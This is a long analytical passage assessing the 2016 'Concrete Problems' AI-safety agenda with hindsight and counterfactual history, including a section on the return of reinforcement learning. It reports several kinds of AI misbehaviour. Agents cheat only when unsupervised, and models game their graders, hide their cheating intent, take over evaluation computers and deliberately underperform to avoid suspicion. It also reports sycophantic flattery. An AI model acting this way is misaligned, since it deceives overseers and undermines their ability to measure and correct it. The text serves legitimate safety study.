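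This reasoning assumes that the person actually checks, and there was evidence in 2016 that people sometimes don't or can't. The risk scores that ProPublica had analysed a month earlier were only advice to the courts. Amodei and colleagues describe a program that displays popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still, so an advertisement that gets an early burst of clicks stays dominant permanently. They expected companies to catch such faults in testing or soon afterwards, at the cost of some revenue. They also describe a classifier that gives a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for human review.

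The year before, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* had included harm through words as a research topic. It warns that an AI could gain influence or trust through how it delivers information to people, and asks how to train researchers to resist manipulation. The AI it describes is superintelligent and locked in a container, so an engineer working on speech recognition could reasonably have thought the topic irrelevant.

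The claim was probably true when it appeared, because it was qualified with "typically" and "relatively". "Typically" makes it a claim about most systems, which a single bad case can't refute, and most systems of this kind in 2016 did modest jobs such as transcribing speech. "Relatively" makes it a comparison, and a misleading risk score can seriously harm a defendant while still doing less harm than a runaway chemical plant.

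The same qualifications limit what the sentence can justify. A claim about typical systems in 2016 is a poor guide to later ones, which were the paper's explicit subject. Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog. He and his colleagues asked what would follow if machines became more autonomous, as they expected, but not what would follow if the output of machines became more convincing or if far more people relied on it.

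There is now good evidence on how persuasive AI has become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the researchers paid them to prepare. In a second experiment, 43 of these debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

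| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points, compared with a chat about something else) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the last experiment, the unrestricted AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

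These results weaken the assumption that a human reader is a dependable safeguard. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The results don't directly refute the 2016 claim, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, which makes the experiments more relevant to misuse than to accidents, and because a donation to a children's charity is not a harm.

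The ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days is a better example of an accident in the paper's own sense. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI partly blamed an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This fits Amodei and colleagues' description of an accident, since a badly chosen objective produced behaviour that the designers did not want, and the harm came through conversation alone.

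Hackenburg and colleagues also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A fault that does little damage in one conversation can do a lot across that many, and it reaches everyone before anybody has noticed a pattern. Output is also less distinct from control than it was, because a developer can feed a language model's text into a program that carries it out as a command. "Limited" is therefore no longer a fair description of systems that talk, though the comparison in the 2016 sentence may well still hold, since an AI that can act has more ways to do damage than one that can only talk.

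### What a list does to a field

A critic could accept all these distinctions and still object that they make no difference in practice, because people remember the list and forget its limits. The blog post announcing *Concrete Problems* supports this objection. Olah included the five problems and the cleaning robot but left out the restriction to accidents and the six related problems, so anyone who read only the post would have seen just five items under the heading of AI safety.

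Blaming the writers for how famous the list became would be outcome bias. But they could hardly have expected the paper to go unnoticed, since they worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Google announced it on its blog. Writers who want a list to be influential have some responsibility for how people will use it.

The evidence on whether the excluded problems then attracted less work is patchy. In *AI safety*, a statistical study of the field's publications, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a "severe lack" of research into concrete AI policies. This fits the objection, since policy was one of the six related problems. However, they date the field's growth from 2015, the year before *Concrete Problems*, so the shortage may predate the list.

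*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field's literature, found that publications had grown since 2016 and that a significant portion concerned safe reinforcement learning, judging by prominent words such as "agent" and "explore". Safe exploration was on the list, so this finding fits too. But a comprehensive survey of safe reinforcement learning had already appeared in 2015, and Amodei and colleagues cite it, so the list may have followed researchers' interests as much as it directed them.

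We can learn even less from funding. FLI gave its survey to people who might apply for its grants, and an FLI grant supported Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so lists of research problems were sometimes connected to funding. But FLI's survey also covered privacy, law and economics, and if it influenced grants at all, it presumably led to some in those subjects too.

The largest count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share about safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent, or from roughly 35 papers a year to about 1,300, and overtook the share about ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it central.

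Part of this gap comes from the definitions. The model had to give each paper a single main subject, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so a paper on racial bias in a chatbot would usually count as ethics. The definitions have less effect on another of the paper's figures. Of the 254 papers focused on race, in any category, only three describe racial harm in terms of safety. Silva and Oduro argue that the separation reflects the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement. Their counts show the separation but can't establish where it came from.

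Silva's definition of safety also allows a rough test of the objection. *Concrete Problems* set aside fairness, privacy, security, abuse and transparency together, in much the same words. If leaving a problem off the list had been enough to keep it out of the field, all five should have stayed out. But Silva follows what is now the usual definition, which counts work on misuse, on securing highly capable systems and on interpreting them as safety research, and assigns fairness and privacy to ethics. Something other than the list must have made the difference, possibly the AI companies' safety policies. According to Silva, most of these set thresholds for weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control but not for discrimination. The list may still have helped to keep fairness out, by giving technical researchers a respectable reason to treat it as somebody else's subject.

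## If deep reinforcement learning had stayed dominant

Slovic and Fischhoff reduced hindsight bias by making people explain how a result could have gone the other way. Applying their method to the agendas means imagining a history in which agents trained by deep RL kept the lead after 2016 and large language models arrived late. The switch to language models is a good excuse for leaving out a problem that would never have come up in that history, but not for leaving out one that would have mattered there too.

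Imagining other histories can change how people judge the real one. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) describes a survey in which Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became inevitable, and also when every more violent ending became impossible. Logically the two questions have the same answer, but the experts saw substantially more room for chance when answering the second. The survey doesn't show which of their answers was nearer the truth.

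### Rules for imagining a different past

It is easy to invent a past that suits one's argument. In 1996 Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such counterfactuals, and Virmajoki (2020) discusses each of them in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*.

| Criterion | What it requires | Application to the agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Name the cause that changes and the effect in question | Language models arrive late; does each missing problem still come up? |
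| Logical consistency | The steps from cause to effect must fit with each other and with the change | Whatever delays language models must not also stop deep RL |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few established facts as possible | Everything up to the end of 2016 stays as it was |
| Theoretical consistency | Rely on well-supported general principles | Agents exploit badly chosen rewards |
| Statistical consistency | Respect known statistical patterns | Leading methods in AI have lost their lead before, so neither history is far-fetched |
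| Projectability | The principles must have consequences that people can check in the real world | If reward causes cheating, more training on reward should bring more of it |

The second criterion is the easiest to break without noticing. The economist Robert Fogel argued that America would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways. A supporter might add that somebody would have invented the car earlier if there had been no railways. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that a theory of invention that implies cars fifty years earlier should also imply that railways would have been invented.

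Lebow doubts that anyone can follow an imagined history very far. His deliberately far-fetched example begins with Mozart living to 65 and ends with no world wars. It takes at least five steps, and even if each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of the whole chain is about 3 per cent. Changes also have side effects. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But he might also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if that had toppled Castro, the missiles would not have been in Cuba.

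Virmajoki is more optimistic, because asking what one change would have caused differs from asking what the world would most likely have been like if it had happened. If a car hit a wall at 100 kilometres an hour, we can say that nobody would have been hurt at 40 without explaining why the driver would have been driving slower. Lebow thinks that such "surgical" changes are unrealistic in history, where causes depend on each other. He is probably right about a full alternative history of AI, with its companies, budgets and products, but the test here only requires us to identify which problems depend on training a model on text.

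### A world of game-players and robots

This imagined history is close to the future that Amodei and colleagues were preparing for, since the promise of reinforcement learning (RL) was their first reason for urgency. They wrote that they would discuss RL agents and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) for concreteness, but that these were "not the only possible paradigms" and that similar issues would probably arise in other kinds of AI. They left open whether other kinds of AI would also bring new problems.

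The smallest plausible change is a delay in the invention of the transformer, a network design that made it much faster to train on large amounts of text. Google researchers published it in June 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it in 2018. If nobody found such a design for another ten years, text predictors would improve slowly and remain useful mainly for translation and phone keyboards. Deep RL would lose less, at least at first. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in April 2019, relied on a type of network that dates from 1997.

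Elster's objection applies here too. If more computing power makes better agents, it should also make better text predictors, as Jozefowicz and colleagues had already shown on a small scale. So the change can only delay large language models, but a ten-year delay is enough for the test.

Safety research from 2017 to 2019 gives some idea of this world, because much of it still concerned agents without language. In the method for learning from human comparisons that Christiano and colleagues published in June 2017, a person picks the better of two short clips of an agent, and a network learns to predict rewards that agree with these choices. If it predicts total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the two clips, it gives the person a probability of

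e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

of preferring the first. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, although nobody had written a reward for a backflip. In another test a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it had grasped it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Jan Leike and others at DeepMind published that November, consists of eight small grid worlds. The agent learns from a reward, while a separate score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers actually want. In one world the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Another world has a forbidden shortcut. Taking it always lowers the hidden score, but the agent loses reward only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. Two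 standard deep RL programs learned to use the shortcut only when the supervisor was away.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (November 2019), which Amodei co-wrote, dealt with safe exploration. Simulated robots move towards goals or push boxes around a floor with hazards on it. The designers keep reward and harm apart, and ask for the behaviour π that solves

maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward, *J*_c the expected total cost of touching hazards, and *d* the most cost the designers will accept. One standard method subtracts λ(*J*_c − *d*) from the reward and raises the weight λ for as long as the cost is above the limit. This kept the robots near the limit, though they earned less reward than robots that ignored the hazards.

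All three projects were about problems on the 2016 list, and none dealt with misuse or testing for dangerous capabilities. If RL had stayed dominant, researchers might well have kept working through the same list for years, even if misuse and dangerous capabilities had also been problems.

### The missing problems without language models

Misuse would clearly still have been a problem if deep RL had stayed dominant. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018, before the first GPT model, so people could see the problem without ChatGPT. RL agents also turned out to have military uses. In August 2020 one beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Three years later a drone trained by deep RL in simulation beat human champions in real races.

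The case for measuring dangerous capabilities is weaker but still good. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued for such tests because pretrained models have abilities that their makers don't know about. Agents trained to play one game can have such abilities too, though this is less obvious. In September 2019 OpenAI described agents that had played hide-and-seek against each other many millions of times and had learned to build shelters, to use ramps to get into them, and to stand on a box and ride it over a wall. The researchers had not known that their simulated world allowed some of these moves. Developers of more general agents would have wanted to find out, for example, whether an agent that had practised on simulated computer networks could break into a real network.

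Deceptive behaviour would also have come up, in a cruder form. Poker programs had learned to bluff by 2017. The hand that fooled the camera presumably did not know it was fooling anyone, and an engineer could blame the camera angle. The agents that used the short cut when the supervisor was absent are harder to dismiss, because they responded directly to whether someone was watching. That experiment needed no methods from after 2016, so researchers at the time could have built an agent that behaves well only under supervision and then looked for ways to detect and correct it.

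The question of moral status is, if anything, easier to raise about RL agents than about chatbots, because RL agents learn from something that resembles pleasure and pain. Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about suffering, raised it in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (October 2014), concluding that such agents matter slightly. His paper came out two months before Soares and Fallenstein's agenda and was about the methods then in fashion.

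The mechanism behind flattery would still have existed, because an agent that learns from human approval has an incentive to look good rather than do well, as the simulated hand did. But the agents could not have praised anyone's essay, because they could not speak. A careful author could have warned that approval is easy to win by the wrong means without foreseeing that millions of people would ask machines for an opinion of their work.

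Attacks through natural-language instructions would largely disappear. Some agents of 2017 could obey short typed commands, such as to fetch an object of a certain colour, but they had small vocabularies and no rules that a user could argue them out of. The nearest equivalent is an attack through the moves an opponent makes. In 2022 researchers trained a program to play strange but legal moves against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games. Amateurs could learn to win the same way. Someone in the imagined history might therefore have warned that a user can defeat a capable agent by ordinary means, but this would not have led them to foresee attacks that hide commands in a web page.

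The problem of removable safety training would mostly disappear too, because agents without pretraining would have little dangerous knowledge to withhold. A *Safety Gym* robot learns to do its task and avoid hazards at the same time. Somebody could retrain it without the penalty for hitting hazards and get an unsafe robot, which would matter for an armed drone, but they would need a simulator.

These answers depend on how general we imagine the agents to be. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought would "foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals", and it would be easy to do that here. Someone who wants to excuse the agendas can imagine agents that only play games and so need few tests for dangerous abilities, while a critic can imagine agents that do office work. But people would have to tell office agents what to do, most conveniently in words, and attacks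 through instructions would then start to become possible again. The results for misuse and moral status are the firmest because they don't depend on how general the agents are.

### Reinforcement learning returns

Tetlock and Belkin's last criterion is that a counterfactual should have checkable consequences, and later events make a check possible here. From 2024 developers again made reinforcement learning central, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes partly to "verifiable rewards" like those in DeepSeek's recipe. If cheating comes from optimising a reward and not from some oddity of early game-playing agents, it should have returned too.

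The early agents did cheat. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published in December 2016, describes an agent that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. Transformer's 2025 article *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* recounts that the agent went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. The article connects this behavior with that of recent language models that were told to beat a stronger chess program and hacked it.

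The best evidence that RL itself is responsible comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The paper tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. These usually look the same, because the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

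The team took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Then they gave both copies a programming task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Stating the grader's preference in the request would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. The team repeated the experiment on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to raise its abilities, before any safety training.

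| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions had the same text pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain the difference between them. The late version had become far more responsive to the grader, not simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

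In 14 further sets of programming tasks, the disagreement was about trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The models' tendency to side with the grader rose on average over the run, though not equally in every set. When the invented documents described a disagreement between other parties, such as users and developers, the models' preference changed little. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

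These were unfinished versions of one model, and safety training may reduce the effect in products. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training will eliminate it. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns full marks, so further training doesn't push it to change. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a test without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

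A smaller experiment shows that reward can directly teach models to cheat. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded them for correct answers, and they learned to look in the file almost every time. The models were about a three-hundredth the size of the leading ones.

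Punishing models for cheating can also backfire. Transformer describes a study in which OpenAI penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

By 2026 cheating was also making it harder to measure what models could do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust. Three months later *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, concluded that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

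Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and helped to invent RLHF, devoted the first of three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 to why AI might try to take over. He and Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, published the lectures with a summary by Wiblin. According to the summary, current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and penalties sometimes make the cheating cleverer. Christiano sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years. He also says that such estimates are not based on a quantitative model and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for his account of how models come to cheat than for his timeline.

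### How well the 2016 list has aged

Reward hacking is one of the field's central problems in 2026, but when ChatGPT came out in 2022, a list of problems illustrated with a cleaning robot could easily look dated because RL had become a finishing step for language models. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi (2026) writes that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is "remarkably close to the one he might have outlined" in 2016.

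That is a guess about what someone would have said, and hindsight may have influenced it because the person guessing knows what happened. The text of the paper is better evidence, and some of it fits recent cases closely. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that is rewarded for using more bleach, because cleaner offices normally use more, and so pours bleach down the drain. One of the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues examined found a hidden grading file and added useless code to its work because the file checked for it. The 2016 paper also points out that every reward has to be computed somewhere, so an agent with enough freedom could tamper with the machinery that computes it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation.

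The paper's hope for experiments has also come true for this problem. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that researchers may progress faster here than in many other areas of alignment because they have many real examples to study. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had to suggest building artificial worlds in which an agent could deceive its own senses.

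Scalable oversight is as important as the paper suggested, but other items on the list have aged less well. The proposed penalties for side effects were designed for agents that had no information about whether people mind broken vases. A language model has learned from text that they do. It may still break one, but the difficulty is then getting it to act on what it has learned.

The revival of RL shouldn't raise anyone's opinion of how carefully the authors worked in 2016. They could not have known that RL would fade and come back, and it may fade again. Rating the same text lower in 2022 and higher in 2026 would be outcome bias both times. But they also forecast that similar issues would arise in other kinds of AI, and for reward hacking that forecast has proved correct.

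The comparison is also limited, because developers still pretrain today's agents on text, and researchers disagree about how much the later training with rewards adds. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a 2025 study that argued RL makes a model find good solutions more reliably but gives it no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. If so, the abilities that make these agents dangerous come mostly from pretraining, which the 2016 list hardly considers.

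Some researchers want agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead, with rewards that adapt to feedback from users. That would bring AI closer to the imagined history. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this plan won't work, because such agents could exploit their rewards or learn the wrong goals.

Pretraining also changes how models cheat. The boat in the racing game had no concept of a game designer and simply repeated whatever had earned points. The late version of o3 had beliefs about what its grader wanted, and the researchers could change those beliefs by training it on documents, which would be impossible with an agent that can't read. *Concrete Problems* suggests, as one remedy, preventing an agent from understanding how its reward is produced. That was reasonable for an agent limited to information from its simulated world,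 but it is much harder to do with a model trained on thousands of pages about how companies train and test such models.

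## Sorting particular omissions

A judge who answers the same questions about every omission has less room to argue towards the verdict he wanted. Six steps cover the ground:

1. State the omission as a claim about one document on one date. Nobody can check "the field ignored misuse", but anyone can check "*Concrete Problems*, published on 21 June 2016, did not set misuse as a research problem".
2. Find the strongest warning that was public before that date.
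3. Look for a declared exclusion, and for the authors' reason.
4. Ask whether the problem would have come up if language models had arrived late.
5. Ask whether anyone could have run an experiment on it with the tools of the day.
6. Compare the warning with others that looked equally good and came to nothing.

If the authors named a problem and set it aside, the omission is a declared exclusion. If they didn't, and the problem would hardly exist without language models, the omission is paradigm-bound. A careful author could have included a problem that would have come up without language models, that people could have tested at the time, and whose warning stood out from competing ones. If the answers are mixed, the judge should report two causes rather than choose one.

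### What one warning was worth

Critics tend to skip the sixth step. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose forty warnings about AI, all of equal standing, were in print by June 2016, and five later proved important. A reader in 2016 who picked one at random would have had a one in eight chance of choosing an important one. All five would look obvious now, partly because people no longer read the other thirty-five.

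Now suppose that four of the five important warnings had strong arguments, compared with seven of the other thirty-five. A reader who considered only strongly argued warnings would have had eleven to choose from.

| Invented example | Picking from all forty | Picking from the eleven strong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one pick is important | 12.5% | 36% |
| Important warnings among five picks, on average | 0.6 | 1.8 |
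| Chance that five picks miss every important one | 49% | 5% |

In the first case, an agenda that listed five problems and missed all the important ones would just be unlucky. In the second, it would look careless, although even careful authors would not have found all five important problems, because the warning about one of them was badly argued. The verdict therefore depends on who decides which arguments were strong, and someone who knows which five warnings came true is likely to find the arguments for them convincing.

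*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studied a real counterpart with far more than forty items, 1,952,029 cables from the US State Department's files for 1973 to 1979. Decades later, official historians selected 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the published record of American foreign policy. The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed to its author from markings such as its classification and whether it was meant for senior officials. When they mixed selected and unselected cables in equal numbers, the correlation between these ratings and the chance of selection was 0.89. Across all the cables it fell to 0.45, and the highest-rated cables were only four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-rated.

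The team also trained a program on the earlier years, including the text of the cables, and tested it on 1979. It flagged 200 cables, 27 of them correctly, while the original ratings flagged 770, 17 of them correctly. Even with this training, the program raised about six false alarms for each success because it had no knowledge of later events. A critic who cites one old warning that came true has an easier task than an author in 2016, who had to judge which warnings would come true.

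### Four omissions from *Concrete Problems*

All four cases concern *Concrete Problems*, so they share a cutoff date. Each confidence rating is a rough estimate of the chance that informed people who did not know what happened later would reach the same verdict.

Deliberate misuse is the easiest omission to sort. Amodei and colleagues named it, defined it in a footnote and left it to others, so it is a declared exclusion (90 per cent). That decision can fairly be criticised, because they gave no reason for it and hardly anyone else was doing the work. Six weeks earlier, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy had published *Unethical Research*, on how somebody might build a malevolent AI, and knew of no previous publication on designing one.

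This omission also has a second cause. The criminal in the footnote trains his own hacking system, and an AI developer can do little about that. In 2026, developers worry mainly about criminals who use a general model that a company trains and offers to the public. The company can test such a model for dangerous knowledge, train it to refuse, and watch for suspicious customers. Nobody sold anything like it in 2016, so the methods of the time made it hard to see the kind of misuse that developers can do most about. The footnote excuses leaving out criminals who train their own systems, but not leaving out the misuse of public models.

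Attacks through natural-language instructions are probably paradigm-bound (75 per cent). Amodei and colleagues did not recognisably exclude them, the problem largely disappears without language models, and the conversational programs of 2016 had no rules that an experimenter could try to get around.

The best evidence against this verdict comes from computer security. Programmers had known since the late 1990s that a website that mixes visitors' text with its database commands may run a command a visitor typed. In August 2015, *Cocaine Noodles*, by Tavish Vaidya and colleagues at Georgetown University, described spoken commands so distorted that people could not understand them, although a phone's voice assistant obeyed them. A reader who knew both facts might have asked what would happen once machines took instructions from everything they read. That could count as a short step under *KSR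 v. Teleflex*, which credits a skilled person with ordinary creativity, but it was short only for someone who already expected machines to read web pages and act on them.

The clearest foreseeable omission is the system that behaves well only while it is weak or watched (80 per cent). Bostrom had warned of such systems two years earlier, in a book that Amodei and colleagues cite. They also had most of the ideas for an experiment, having described a robot that hides from people and an agent that avoids "trip wires", which are weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in its surroundings so that they can stop it if it exploits one. In one more paragraph, they could have proposed training an agent whose supervisor is sometimes absent. DeepMind trained such agents seventeen months later, using standard methods.

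Good behaviour that lasts only while an agent is weak is harder to test for, but Stuart Armstrong of Oxford had already sketched a toy test on LessWrong in January 2016. In his test, set in a video game, an agent behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower its overseer. The bibliography of *Concrete Problems* lists three earlier pieces by Armstrong, including an informal request for help with a mathematical problem.

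This omission was also partly deliberate, since Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid speculation about extreme scenarios. That explains why they left out superintelligence, but not why they left out an agent on a small grid.

A sceptic could reply that the toy experiments miss Bostrom's point. A simple agent learns to wait only after it has lost reward for misbehaving, whereas Bostrom's AI would work out beforehand that waiting is to its advantage, which no system of 2016 could do. The sixth step also raises a problem, because the rapid takeover that Bostrom feared in the same book has not happened. But that step matters less when a test is easy to run, because an author can suggest testing a warning without believing it.

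Harm from systems that only converse was slightly more likely than not to be foreseeable (55 per cent). Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, reported in 1976 that even brief contact with it could bring on delusional thinking in normal people. FLI's survey had listed manipulation through words as a research topic. Amodei and colleagues mention manipulation in passing, writing that a designer might want an agent to earn reward without trying to manipulate human behaviour. Experiments were also possible. In 2014 Facebook's researchers published one on 689,003 users, in which hiding some cheerful or gloomy posts slightly changed the mood of what people wrote.

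However, Weizenbaum's warning was forty years old and little had come of it, so it looked like a false alarm. The Facebook effect was tiny, and it came from selecting which friends' posts people saw, not from conversation with a machine. It was hard to foresee in 2016 that within seven years machines would talk so much better and to so many more people, a change that depended on language models.

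| Omission from *Concrete Problems* | Named and set aside? | Arises without language models? | Experiment possible by June 2016? | Main verdict | Second cause | Confidence in main verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Yes, without a reason | Yes | In part | Declared exclusion | Paradigm-bound, for misuse of a company's general model | 90% |
| Attacks through natural-language instructions | No | Hardly | Only on voice assistants | Paradigm-bound | Little contact with computer security | 75% |
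| Good behaviour only while weak or watched | Only as part of "extreme scenarios" | Yes | Yes, in toy form | Foreseeable | A choice to avoid speculation | 80% |
| Harm from systems that only converse | No, but described as relatively limited | In part | Yes, on how output affects people | Foreseeable | Paradigm-bound, for the scale of the harm | 55% |

### Raters who do not know the outcome

People who dispute these verdicts mostly disagree about what an informed person would have thought in 2016. The ideal judge would know the record up to June 2016 and nothing later. No such judge exists, but a real judge may still be unaware of some particular part of what happened later.

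Historians have proposed something similar, called "retrodiction tournaments" (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, *Predicting the Past*, 2025). The organisers collect documents from newly opened archives, explain the background to experts and ask them to predict what the documents contain. The experts know how the period turned out but have not seen the documents. Philip Tetlock, who helped to draw up the criteria for counterfactuals, is a co-author. *Predicting the Past* also recommends that scholars who disagree settle in advance which predictions matter and how to test them.

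The equivalent files here would be drafts of the agendas, emails between their authors and comments from early readers. Someone who thinks attacks through instructions were foreseeable should give a fair chance that at least one of these documents mentions them, while someone who thinks the methods of the time hid such attacks should give a very low one. Before anyone opened the files, both would agree on what counts as a mention and write down a probability. Gill and colleagues concede that some evidence never comes to light. A search would also show only which problems the authors had thought of, and they may have missed some that they should have considered.

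Another design hides the outcome of each warning. Organisers would gather several dozen warnings from before June 2016, including those that came to nothing, remove the names, rewrite them all in the same plain language and ask people to rate the arguments. A rater such as a structural engineer has heard of chatbots but may not know that hidden commands in web pages became a problem. However, she also can't tell whether an experiment was feasible in 2016, and anyone who can probably knows how the warnings turned out. The raters could still settle how strong the arguments looked, which the invented example left open.

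The organisers know the outcome, and their choice of items can reveal it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found this fault in backtests, where researchers ask a language model to forecast events as if from an earlier date. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster given the question in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is no, because the testers already have an answer. The paper found that timing revealed the answers to at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set and at least 10 per cent in another. Similarly, a rater asked about hidden commands in web pages may guess from the question itself that they became a problem.

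Search results for old material also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, they got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only in the pandemic. A search engine in 2026 will probably similarly favour the 2015 AI safety papers that later became well known. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple search methods that match words and use no learned measure of importance, though they acknowledge that the results may be much worse.

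They also criticise a set of questions that other researchers had written from later news reports. By their admittedly subjective estimate, more than 90 per cent were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. A list of "warnings of 2016" compiled from the problems of 2026 would have the same fault.

### Models trained only on earlier text

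A language model can be free of hindsight in a way that no expert can, provided that its training text stops early enough. Telling a current model to ignore what it learned later works badly, though it is cheaper. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some questions had been settled before any of the models' training ended, and others after all of it had. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have read. The instruction removed only 48 per cent of that advantage. It worked best on business questions and worst on politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage. If so, it may also work badly on questions about AI, since few events in technology have had more coverage than ChatGPT.

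Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the others, although 98.8 per cent of their written reasoning didn't refer to anything after the cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a stricter method that splits a model's explanation into separate claims and checks whether each was knowable at the time. That should catch explicit references to later events, but Li and colleagues found that knowledge can affect a forecast without appearing in the explanation. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) is less pessimistic and reports both potential and limitations in instructing models to ignore later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions are especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. The question of which 2016 warnings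 deserved attention is of this kind.

A small leak can do a lot of damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a model's forecast *P* is a mixture of the honest forecast *P*ₕ and the true outcome *Y* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

*P* = (1 − *w*)*P*ₕ + *wY*

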